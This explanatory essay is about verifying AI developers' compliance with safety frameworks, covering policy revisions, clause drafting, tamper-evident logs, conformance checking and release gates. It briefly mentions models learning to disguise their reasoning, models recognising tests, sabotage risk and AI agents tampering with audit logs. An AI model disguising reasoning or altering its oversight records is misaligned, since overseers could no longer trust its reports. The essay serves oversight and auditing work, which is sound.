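Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. The late evaluations and the replaced tasks support the case for flexibility, if Anthropic is right that both departures improved the testing. Rigid rules can also discourage the honesty needed to enforce them. GovAI reports that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it argued that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because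 doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

A company could avoid ever accumulating a record of breaches by rewriting each rule it struggles with. Good revisions are hard to tell from convenient ones, as one threshold in Anthropic's policy shows. From March 2025, the policy had a separate threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later without that threshold, and GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits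 to writing the affirmative case.

A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to apply. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination. The Risk Reports in the new policy may also contain some of the same analysis. But even if the work continued, outsiders can no longer hold the company to the original rule.

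Many revisions are harmless, and some make the checker's job easier by making a rule clearer. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities as a whole, not to the productivity of researchers.

Anthropic has also kept the old versions of its policy available, with marked-up comparisons for most of the revisions. Checkers need the old versions because they have to use the text in force when the work took place, and four versions took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. A fair practice would be to record a missed requirement against the old wording and apply the new wording only to later work. Anthropic did roughly this in 2024, when it reported the four shortfalls alongside the revised policy.

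### Five ways to write one clause

Suppose the framework of Larch's fictional developer says "conduct thorough testing before release". Nobody could prove a breach unless the team had done almost nothing. The table shows five ways to rewrite the clause, using the letters from the earlier example: A for the capability evaluation, B for the safeguard test, C for the risk report, D for the sign-off and R for release.

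| Form | "Conduct thorough testing before release", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Carry out A, B, C, D and R, once each and in that order. |
| Declarative constraints | B must precede R. After every change to the weights, A must take place before the next R. |
| Control framework | For each release, the evaluation lead runs A and B on the release file and stores the signed results. A second person confirms that both results are present. |
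| Process-maturity framework | The testing process must reach level 4 of 5, with a written method, trained staff, measured error rates and a review after each release. |
| Safety case | Before R, the developer must present a written argument, with evidence, that Larch will not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. |

The fixed sequence is the easiest to check. It permits only one of the 120 possible orders of the five steps, so almost any irregularity is easy to spot. But many irregularities are harmless. For example, a team would break the rule if it tested the safeguards first, or if it found a flaw, fixed it and ran the safeguard test again.

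Declarative constraints avoid this by stating only what matters and permitting everything else. DECLARE, a declarative language for describing business processes, has a "precedence" rule that forbids one event until another has happened and a "response" rule that requires one event to be followed eventually by another. Larch needs only four conditions: A precedes C, B precedes C, C precedes D, and D precedes R. These permit exactly the two orders that the framework allows, and staff may repeat a test. If the drafter required only that A and B precede R, 40 of the 120 possible orders would pass, including some in which the executive signs before any testing.

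These rules need careful drafting. Write M for a change to the weights, and suppose the log reads B, R, M, R. It satisfies "B must precede R", because a safeguard test did come before both releases, although nobody tested the changed model. "Every M must be followed by A" has a different hole. The log M, R, A satisfies it even though the evaluation came after the release, and a developer that has not yet run A can always say that it still intends to. The second constraint in the table closes both holes for the capability evaluation. In the temporal logic on which DECLARE rests, it reads:

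□(M → (¬R W A))

The square means "at every point in the log", the arrow means "if this, then", and the bracket on the right means "no release unless and until A happens". The safeguard test would need a matching rule. Neither rule requires the model to pass, so a drafter who cares about the result has to add that requirement.

A deadline can also keep a duty from being postponed indefinitely. OpenAI introduced one in August 2026 for alerts that suggest a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If the log records accurate times, a person or software can use them to check whether staff acted in time, but not whether they were right to call an alert false.

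A control framework divides the policy into small duties, each with an owner and a piece of evidence. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers could translate a company's safety framework into such controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. Giving each duty an owner makes it much harder for two teams to assume that the other ran a test, which is one possible explanation for Larch's missing safeguard test. However, every control can pass even if the safety work as a whole is poor. The evaluation lead at Larch could run weak versions of A and B, sign both results and still fully satisfy the clause.

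The same researchers describe a process framework, in which a reviewer checks whether each process reaches a target level of maturity. This suits work whose details keep changing. A mature team would notice that its elicitation lacked best-of-N prompting and add it, even if no rule mentioned the technique. But maturity describes a team's habits. A company at level 4 could have released Larch without a safeguard test, and the clause as written would not clearly make that a breach.

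A safety case comes closest to addressing what people want to know, which is whether the model is safe to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes its argument as "defensible", which implies that someone competent will challenge it. The developer can use whatever tests suit the model, so the requirement does not go out of date, but the checker has no clear way to tell whether it has been met. The checker can confirm from a log that the document exists and who approved it, but a missing test may show up only as a weak step in a long argument, and two competent reviewers may disagree about how weak it is.

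Zhao tries to keep safety cases current by building them from machine-readable claims. Each claim records a property, a description, a way of measuring it, the result, the test conditions and evidence that includes a digest of the model. In one example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a standard set of attacks. When engineers change or combine components, fixed rules determine what happens to the old claims. For example, when a model is trained on a dataset claimed to contain no personal information, a rule replaces that claim with a score for how well the model resists leaking memorised data, which testers measure by attacking the model.

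Rules like these save a lot of retesting, but they can be wrong. Zhao suggests, as a conservative rule, that two models voting together could take the lower of their two robustness scores, so that scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. The true score can be lower. If an error by either model can spoil the joint answer, and the two models fail on different inputs, the pair will fail on 20% + 40% = 60% of inputs, and its score should be 0.4. The record would then show 0.6 for a combination that nobody had tested.

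A developer can use more than one form. Constraints are good for fixing the order of events, controls for specifying who must produce what, and a safety case for explaining why the evidence is enough. It seems sensible to use each for its strength and to keep simple facts out of the safety case, where the long argument makes them hardest to check.

### Testing before and after safeguards

A good example of a precise requirement is the proposal in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) that developers evaluate each model twice, once without its safeguards to measure the dangerous things it can do, and once with them to see whether it refuses. The paper found that most companies reported only one of the two evaluations.

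They illustrated the idea with four models of the time. Because they had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
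|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only one column would misjudge the models. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on knowledge, although one complied far more often than the other. The compliance column makes o1 look like the two models below it, but an attacker who got past o1's refusals would have a more knowledgeable assistant. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary.

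This rule is easy to verify. The log should contain two results with two digests, one for the version without safeguards and one for the release version. There is still some room for argument about what counts as a version without safeguards. Anthropic had reported tests on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Bowen and colleagues complain that it did not clearly define the term. If a supposedly unprotected version still refuses some questions, the first test will understate the model's capabilities. The rule also does not specify how hard testers should attack the safeguards, although Bowen and colleagues do ask for tests against adversaries. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had already promised a similar comparison, a scorecard with risk levels before and after mitigation.

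### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases, the least checklist-like of the five forms, to training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which software rewards a model for doing well on tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

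The guidelines include many steps that someone could check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress.

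The approval requirements are similarly concrete. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people should review each safety case, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically, which leaves less to human discretion than the 30-minute rule.

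The guidelines also ask for dissenting views and a complete account of the remaining risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but worries about relying on lists, and doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The objection is fair, because a list of risks contains only those that someone thought of, even if a reviewer can confirm that a section on remaining risk exists and that a named person challenged it.

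The proposal has two limits as an aid to verification before release. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. A full safety case is also an aspiration, so it is unclear how far short of one a document could fall before a run had to stop. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. A checker could look for that review in each model's record, but would also need to know what standard the reviewers applied to judge whether the model should have passed.

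### Box-ticking

A team that cares only about filling in a safety form can complete it without learning anything. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, argues that companies need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the culture in which people build AI systems. He wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

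*Certified Safe* (2024) recounts a case from 1937, when the American company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its control laboratory tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

But this is an argument for a better list at least as much as for a vaguer one. The law that followed in 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the rule in 1937 had been "test the product thoroughly", the laboratory could have claimed it had complied. Homewood and colleagues trace box-ticking to vagueness, warning that a compliance review can become an empty exercise when a commitment is so loose that a wide range of behaviour satisfies it.

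Robinson is probably right that culture matters more than any single rule, and a careful team will find dangers that no drafter foresaw. But outsiders cannot inspect a culture directly, and a company with a poor one will do the minimum under either kind of rule. With a precise rule, outsiders can at least find out what the minimum was and whether the company did it.

A requirement can be precise without including a number. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with "if-then" commitments. For example, an earlier Anthropic policy said that the company "may also solicit" outside expert input before a final decision, so it would have complied whether or not it consulted anyone. A better clause would name the conditions that trigger the consultation, such as a test result close to a danger threshold. If a company expects its methods to change, as Google did with its security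 measures, Homewood and colleagues suggest that it name the sources of information it will follow, explain how it will choose among new measures and make someone responsible for adopting them. The company can then change its methods without making the commitment meaningless.

### A plan before the work, and a reason for each departure

A developer can also keep the general policy short and require a detailed plan for each model. The team writes the plan before testing begins and records a reason whenever it departs from it. This way, the developer does not need to predict which tests will suit a model two years from now, but the team still has to commit to a plan before it sees the results.

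*Certified Safe* proposes a demanding version of this, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. While a company trains a large model under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the company would plan a set of experiments to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and could deploy the model only if the results met the requirements. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them. Planning for each model separately makes the list easier to write, because it only has to suit one model, but does little to make the experiments easier to design.

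A private company could do something similar by itself. Suppose that on March 1, Larch's evaluation team signs a plan for the capability evaluation. The team will use 60 tasks, allow 20 attempts at each, give the model a browser and a code editor, and stop improving its prompts when two successive rounds each raise the score by less than two percentage points. On March 3, the browser fails on eight tasks. The team runs them without it and records the change, the reason and the name of the person who agreed. A reviewer can see what the team intended and what it did, and can ask whether the eight tasks needed a browser. The stopping rule is somewhat arbitrary, but the team chose it before knowing whether the score would be inconvenient.

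Such a plan would have helped with all four of Anthropic's shortfalls, some more than others. Anthropic would have recorded the three-day delay and the replaced tasks as departures from the plan, with respectable reasons, and would have had less need to change the interval for every later model. Listing the elicitation techniques would have let a knowledgeable reader spot the missing ones before testing began. The scaling buffer would have been the hardest shortfall to address, because Anthropic could not explain how each test established a sixfold margin and would have had to say so in the plan.

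A team using this method can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. Departures can also become so routine that the plan no longer constrains anyone, especially if the same person requests and approves them. Someone outside the testing team should therefore read the plan before work starts, and a separate person should approve any departure that removes or weakens a test. The team could also write the plan after seeing the results and backdate it, so the company should record the plan's digest on March 1 somewhere the team cannot edit.

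## Audit logs that reveal a skipped step

A checker could find Larch's missing safeguard test only by comparing the log with a list of required steps, because a log records what happened and has no entry for a test that nobody ran. Someone must finish the list, like the testing plan, before the work begins. Otherwise, whoever writes it could leave out any steps the team skipped.

Each line of the list should be specific enough for software to match it to a log entry. "Safeguard test, version 4, on the release file, after the last change to the weights" is much easier to match than "safeguard testing". The system should mark every step as missing at the start and change that status only when it receives evidence that the step was done.

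### What an entry should contain

The log in the earlier example gave only a date, a team, a step and a digest. That was enough to find a missing test, but a perfunctory test would have looked the same as a thorough one. A more useful entry for Larch's capability evaluation might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | A: capability evaluation | Match the entry to a line on the list |
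| Model digest | 7c1e… | Confirm that the team tested the release file |
| Test version | Digest of the 60-task set | Detect replaced or deleted tasks |
| Settings | 20 attempts per task; browser and code editor; no browser on eight tasks | Compare the elicitation with the plan |
| Actor | Named engineer, with signature | Know whom to question |
| Time | Start and end of the run, and time of logging | Check the order and duration |
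| Result | Solved 11 of 60 tasks; alert threshold 20 | See whether the model passed |
| Raw output | Link to the transcripts, with their digest | Recalculate the result |

The raw output is probably the most useful field and the easiest to neglect. At 20 attempts on each of 60 tasks, there should be 1,200 transcripts. If there are only 300, the team ran a smaller test than it recorded. A reviewer can also reread a few transcripts to see whether the model failed or the browser crashed. Some transcripts will contain dangerous information, so the log can hold only their digests while the company keeps the files under tighter control.

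In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose similar fields for the automated systems that build and release language models. The fields would record when a training run started and ended, a checksum of its logs, the digests of the files it produced and hashes of the evaluation results. This is a short position paper, and they have not yet tested the design.

The log should also record the input, because the model may not receive exactly what the tester wrote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a signed, timestamped record designed for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The record links the digest of the original application to the digest of the cleaned-up text that the model read, and both to the model, the scoring rubric and the output. A safety team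 could do the same with its test prompts, which software might shorten or reformat before the model reads them. Bicakci notes that such a record does not show that an evaluation was fair or correct.

### The state of each step

A blank cell in a spreadsheet could mean that a test failed, that someone excused it or that everyone forgot. A checker needs to tell these apart, so each step should have one of five states:

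| State | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Passed | A complete entry for this model's digest, with a result that meets the standard |
| Failed | A complete entry, with a result that does not meet the standard |
| Waived | A waiver that has not expired |
| Not applicable | The rule that makes the step unnecessary, the facts behind that judgement and the name of whoever made it |
| Missing | None |

Software identifies missing steps by comparing the list of required steps with the log, so employees never enter that status themselves. If a run crashes halfway, the step is still missing because the run produced no result. A waived step becomes missing again when the waiver expires. A failed test still satisfies a rule that only requires the team to run it.

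"Not applicable" is the state most open to abuse. A team may be able to mark a step as not applicable on its own, even if a waiver would need a senior executive's approval. Google's judgement that a new version has no meaningful new capabilities would be recorded as "not applicable".

Tan and colleagues want their system's record to list missing claims and failed claims separately. This helps whoever handles the problem, because a failed test may call for more work on the model, while a missing test may only need to be run.

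### The missing record at Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The panel, called a mid exit door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing since before Boeing delivered the airplane.

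The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the error to a repair. On September 1, 2023, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Mechanics couldn't reach them until someone opened the plug, which meant removing the bolts. Boeing's procedures require a "removal record" when someone disturbs a finished installation. The record lists the work needed to restore it and the inspections that must follow.

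Someone had opened the door plug by 10:53 on September 18, but investigators found no removal record. Without one, Boeing's system did not require an inspection when someone closed the plug the next day. At a hearing the following August, Boeing's head of quality testified that the company still had no paperwork for the removal, as Flying's *NTSB Grills Boeing Over Max 9 Door Plug Loss* reported.

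On September 20, a Boeing inspector gave the final sign-off on the job that had included the rivet repair. She later told investigators that this involved checking that every listed step of the repair had a sign-off, and did not involve looking at the airplane. By then, interior panels covered the plug. Her check could not have revealed the problem because the relevant inspection was not on her list.

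Boeing's list was incomplete because the removal record was required only when someone opened the plug, and the production system had no record that anyone had. AI developers face the same difficulty with a rule such as "repeat the evaluation after every change to the weights". If an engineer changes the weights without logging it, software that relies on the log will not list a new evaluation as required. Comparing the digests of the tested and released files would still reveal the change. To detect changes outside the weights, such as new tools, the developer would also need a digest of the model's configuration.

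Evidence of the opening did exist in the tracking tool Boeing staff used to coordinate repairs, but its messages did not count as production records. On September 17, someone wrote, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." The next morning, staff reported in one message that a mechanic was opening the door and in another that access was available. Anyone who had compared those messages with the removal records could have asked that day why there was no record for this airplane.

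The NTSB had to make that comparison after the accident. Its investigators used text messages, photographs, timecards and records of employees entering the work area to work out when the plug was open. One photograph, sent at about 18:39 on September 19, shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The investigators never established who opened or closed it. The 17 production-line employees they interviewed all said they did not know, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

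Boeing's records do contain 62 earlier cases, going back to 2018, in which staff opened or removed such a plug and created the right paperwork. This suggests that people often followed the procedure, but a search of the paperwork finds only documented openings. The NTSB also found that the procedure was hard to use and had at least a ten-year history of compliance problems. The employee with the most experience of opening these plugs, who said he would normally create the record himself, was on leave.

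The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends clearer guidance on when staff need a removal record and regular training in recognising those cases. These measures are sensible, but they still rely on the person doing the work to start the record. Comparing the records with a second source, such as the tracking tool, would help catch cases where that person forgets.

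### Hash chains

The missing inspection at Boeing could go unnoticed without anyone tampering with the records. But if someone hides a test, outsiders need a log in which they can detect alterations. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by using each entry's digest to calculate the next entry's digest.

Suppose that Larch's team did run the safeguard test, on March 6, and the model failed. The first three entries would form a chain like this, with invented digests:

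| Entry | Content | What the software hashes | Resulting digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3, A, passed | Entry 1 | 41b0… |
| 2 | March 6, B, failed | Entry 2 and 41b0… | 9e27… |
| 3 | March 9, C, report written | Entry 3 and 9e27… | d35a… |

If someone changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 2, its digest will no longer be 9e27…. The software used 9e27… to calculate the digest of entry 3, so a checker who repeats the calculation will not get d35a…. Deleting entry 2 causes the same mismatch.

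A person who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate everything after it. The new chain will be consistent but end in a different digest. A checker can detect the change only if someone outside the company already holds the original final digest (d35a…). The developer therefore has to send out the latest digest regularly. Until it sends out a digest, it can also delete the most recent entries without leaving a mismatch.

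How much protection a log needs depends on whom the checker distrusts. Schneier and Kelsey designed logs for a machine that an attacker might take over, so that the attacker cannot alter entries made before the takeover without detection. This would suit a developer worried about intruders, or about its own AI agents gaining access to the log. It is less useful to a regulator, who cannot assume that the developer was honest from the start.

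In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume, as a regulator would, that whoever runs the log is untrusted, and they rely on outside auditors to challenge it. They also point out that an auditor checking a hash chain has to work through every entry between two points to confirm that nothing changed. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is present might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, compared with about 3 kilobytes using their method.

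### Merkle trees and transparency logs

Crosby and Wallach achieve this with a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs instead of in a line. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries:

```
                   root
                /        \
             k              l
           /   \          /   \
         g       h      i       j
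        / \     / \    / \      |
       a   b   c   d  e   f     |
       |   |   |   |  |   |     |
entry  1   2   3   4  5   6     7
```

The software hashes each entry, producing digests a to f for the first six and j for the seventh. It then hashes a with b to get g, c with d to get h, and so on until only one digest, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The log's operator signs the root and gives it to outsiders.

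Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that entry 4 is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests c, g and l. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get d, hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h to get k, and finally hashes k with l. If the result equals the root, entry 4 is in the log, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing any other entries.

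An inclusion proof needs roughly one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of one million entries takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the log had four entries when the auditor last looked, and its root was k. The operator supplies l, and the auditor hashes k with l. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the earlier log had three entries instead, the auditor needs four digests: c, d, g and l. The auditor rebuilds the old root from c and g, and the new root from all four. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests.

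With these two proofs, outsiders can check an append-only audit log for deleted or altered entries. Such a log is called a transparency log. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website, a criminal may be able to impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and a browser can refuse any certificate that lacks a signed receipt from a log. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it did not request.

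The bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot an entry that should not be in the log. An AI auditor is often looking for a missing entry instead, and may know very little about what the developer was supposed to do. A public log of evaluations would therefore be much less useful without a public list of required steps.

An inclusion proof cannot show that an entry is absent. An auditor could check by reading the whole log, but a developer may not want to reveal it. Crosby and Wallach attach labels to the entries and include summaries of the labels in the tree, so that the operator can prove, without revealing the whole log, that a search returned every matching entry. If an auditor asked for all the safeguard tests on digest 7c1e… and received none, they would know that the operator had not withheld any. This works only if staff labelled the entries correctly.

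The operator could also keep two logs, showing the regulator a version that contains a failed test and customers a version without it, each with a valid root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave its solution outside their specification, so users must trust each log's operator to some extent. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the operator publish them. A developer could easily publish a root every day, since competitors could learn almost nothing about the entries from it.

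None of this takes much computing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could add 1,750 events a second using one processor core, far more than a log of safety steps would need. Finding people to check the log is harder. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering will go undetected if nobody examines the log.

### False and omitted entries

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. On September 6, 2023, a contract mechanic and a contract inspector working for Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems recorded that mechanics had replaced five faulty rivets on an airplane. Boeing's own inspectors examined the rivets that day and found that somebody had only painted over them. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one. The record alone would not have revealed the error, because two people had vouched for the false entry and it would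 have had a valid inclusion proof in a Merkle tree.

An omitted entry is a bigger problem, because a log can protect only the entries it contains. If Larch's team runs a safeguard test and never logs it, the tree will be complete and consistent without it. Crosby and Wallach trust the people submitting events to follow the procedure for adding them, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change a correctly added event without detection. For safety steps, the people submitting events may have a reason to leave some out.

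### Replaying a log against the expected process

Once a checker has a log that nobody has altered, software can compare it with the expected steps. Conformance checking is a family of methods for doing this, developed in process mining, a field that studies how organisations work by analysing their event logs. In one method, token replay, the software moves counters through a diagram of the permitted process as it reads the log.

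Each step in the diagram consumes tokens that earlier steps produced and produces new ones. For Larch, the process begins with one token. An opening step replaces it with two, which mark the capability evaluation (A) and the safeguard test (B) as due. Each test consumes its "due" token and produces a "done" token. The risk report (C) needs both "done" tokens. The sign-off (D) and the release (R) each consume one token and produce one, and the software removes the last token at the end.

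Larch's actual log was A, C, D, R, without a safeguard test. Replaying it gives these counts:

| Event | Consumed | Produced | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process begins | 0 | 1 | |
| Opening step | 1 | 2 | |
| A: capability evaluation | 1 | 1 | |
| C: risk report | 2 | 1 | The "B done" token is missing |
| D: sign-off | 1 | 1 | |
| R: release | 1 | 1 | |
| Process ends | 1 | 0 | The "B due" token remains |
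| Total | 7 | 7 | 1 missing, 1 remaining |

When the software reaches C and cannot find the "B done" token, it counts one missing token and carries on as if the token were there. It then calculates the log's fitness, a score from 0 to 1. With p tokens produced, c consumed, m missing and r remaining, the formula is:

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

For Larch, this is ½(1 − 1/7) + ½(1 − 1/7) = 6/7, or about 0.86. A manager who saw "86% conformance" on a dashboard might be satisfied, even though the developer had released a model without testing its safeguards.

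The score is a poor guide because it treats every departure from the diagram in much the same way. Here are the results for four possible logs:

| Log | What happened | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, R | Everything in order | 1.00 |
| A, B, B, C, D, R | The team ran the safeguard test twice | 0.89 |
| A, C, D, R | Nobody ran the safeguard test | 0.86 |
| C, D, R | Nobody ran either test | 0.67 |

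Running an extra safeguard test is harmless and may be a good idea, but a developer that does so scores almost as badly as one that runs no tests. The developer that runs no tests still scores two-thirds for writing a report, signing it and releasing the model.

Averaging fitness across releases makes a skipped step even harder to see. If a developer makes 100 releases, 99 with perfect logs and one like Larch's, its average fitness is above 0.998. Adding paperwork to the process also raises the score. In a simple sequence of 50 required steps, a log that omits one has a fitness of 0.98, even if the omitted step is the only safety test.

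The checker needs a yes-or-no answer for mandatory steps. Every mandatory step must be passed, validly waived or not applicable for the digest the developer is about to release, and one missing step fails the whole log. Declarative constraints like those described earlier can express this directly. Token replay is still useful for finding where a process tends to go wrong. If dozens of releases lack a token at the same point, staff may not understand the requirement, as seems to have happened with Boeing's removal procedure.

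On September 1, 2023, Boeing workers fitted insulation to the fuselage before colleagues had completed the check that was supposed to come first. Boeing found this in a review after the accident, but both jobs were in its production records, so software could have flagged the wrong order the same day. It would not have flagged the open door plug, because neither the opening nor the closing was in those records.

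### Backdated entries

Suppose a journalist asks about Larch's safeguards on March 20, nine days after its release. An employee then adds an entry for a safeguard test and dates it March 7. In a hash chain, this entry will come after the entry for the March 11 release, so its date will be out of order. To place it before the release, the employee would have to rebuild the chain from March 7 onwards, and anyone who holds a digest from March 11 could detect that.

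An outside timestamping service can hold such a digest without seeing the log. The developer sends the service its latest digest, and the service signs it together with the time. If the developer does this every evening, an employee has less than a day to slip in a backdated entry. The timestamp proves that the entry existed by that evening, but the team might have run the test weeks earlier on a different model, or not at all.

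Someone outside the team can also make old results harder to reuse by publishing a random number on the morning of the test. The team uses that number to select the prompts from a large collection, so results for that exact selection are very unlikely to have existed the day before.

People sometimes run a test properly but log it late, so each entry should give both the time of the test and the time of logging. The logging software should fill in the logging time. An explained two-day gap is much less suspicious than an altered date.

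### Tests repeated until one passes

An accurate log can still mislead if the team records only passing runs. Suppose Larch must refuse at least 95 of 100 hostile prompts. Its true refusal rate is 92%, so it should fail, but it has about an 18% chance of passing by luck on each run. If the team draws fresh prompts each time and stops at the first pass, Larch's chance of passing is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%, within five runs and 86% within ten.

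Suppose the five scores are 91, 93, 90, 92 and 95. A log with only the last score contains a genuine pass, with real transcripts and a valid signature. A reviewer who has all five can see that Larch refused 461 of 500 prompts, or 92.2%, and missed the standard.

The developer can require staff to register each test run before it starts. The software assigns the run a number and logs the model digest, test version, settings and pass mark. If the team abandons the run, or dislikes the result and doesn't record it, the registration remains without a result, and a reviewer can ask what happened. A ban on repeat runs would be too strict, because there are good reasons to repeat a test, such as a crashed server.

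The plan should also state which result counts when a test is run several times. In a capability evaluation, the highest score is the cautious choice because the team wants to know how much the model can do. In a safeguard test, the highest refusal rate makes the safeguard look best, so the lowest or combined rate would be safer.

### Runs that nobody registers

A team could get around registration by doing trial runs in private and registering a run only when it expected to pass. To detect this, a checker needs records that the team did not create to prove compliance, like the timecards and photographs the NTSB used.

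For AI models, the most promising source is the record of computing jobs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) uses this record to find unlisted models. Auditors obtain an inventory of every model that the company developed or modified during the period. They check it against the logs of training jobs and the systems that deploy models, and only then choose a sample and look for evidence that those models were tested before release. Without this check, a company could keep an untested model out of the sample by leaving it off the inventory.

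The same method works for test runs. If the computing records show that five jobs loaded digest 7c1e… together with the safeguard test, but the log contains only one run, the team has to explain the other four, some of which may have crashed. Software can make this comparison for every model, which is better than sampling for checking whether an entry exists. If one model out of 200 is missing a test, an auditor who samples 10 has only a 5% chance of picking it. Sampling makes more sense for reading transcripts, which takes time and expertise.

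Computing records have weaknesses too. The developer usually controls them, although one that rents its computers will also have bills from the cloud provider. Large jobs are also much easier to spot in the records than small ones. A rehearsal with 100 prompts might take a few minutes on a server that staff were already using for other work, and an auditor would have little chance of noticing it. For a test that small, it may work better for someone outside the team to keep the prompts secret until the team has registered the run.

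## Release gates that refuse a model without evidence

Comparing Larch's log with the list of required steps would reveal the missing safeguard test. But if nobody compares them until March 20, customers will already have had the model for nine days. A release gate is software in the deployment process that makes the same comparison before a model is released.

Software companies have used similar gates for years to keep untested code from reaching customers, so most of the parts already exist. These gates are good at checking which file a piece of evidence describes and who signed it, but much worse at checking whether the evidence is reliable.

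### How a gate decides

Suppose Larch's release engineer asks to release the model on March 11. The gate goes through eight steps:

1. **Identify the model.** The gate computes the digest from the file itself, so it does not depend on what the engineer types in. The result is 7c1e….
2. **Collect the evidence.** It fetches every attestation that names 7c1e… and matches each one to the list of required steps.
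3. **Check the signatures.** If anyone has altered an attestation since its author signed it, this check fails.
4. **Check the signers.** The gate looks up whether each key's owner may sign for that step, so the release engineer cannot sign for the safeguard test.
5. **Check freshness.** The gate rejects any attestation that has passed its expiry date.
6. **Check the order.** Both tests must come before the risk report, and the report before the sign-off.
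7. **Apply the policy.** These are the rules about results, such as a minimum of 95 refusals in 100 hostile prompts.
8. **Decide, and log the decision** with the evidence behind it.

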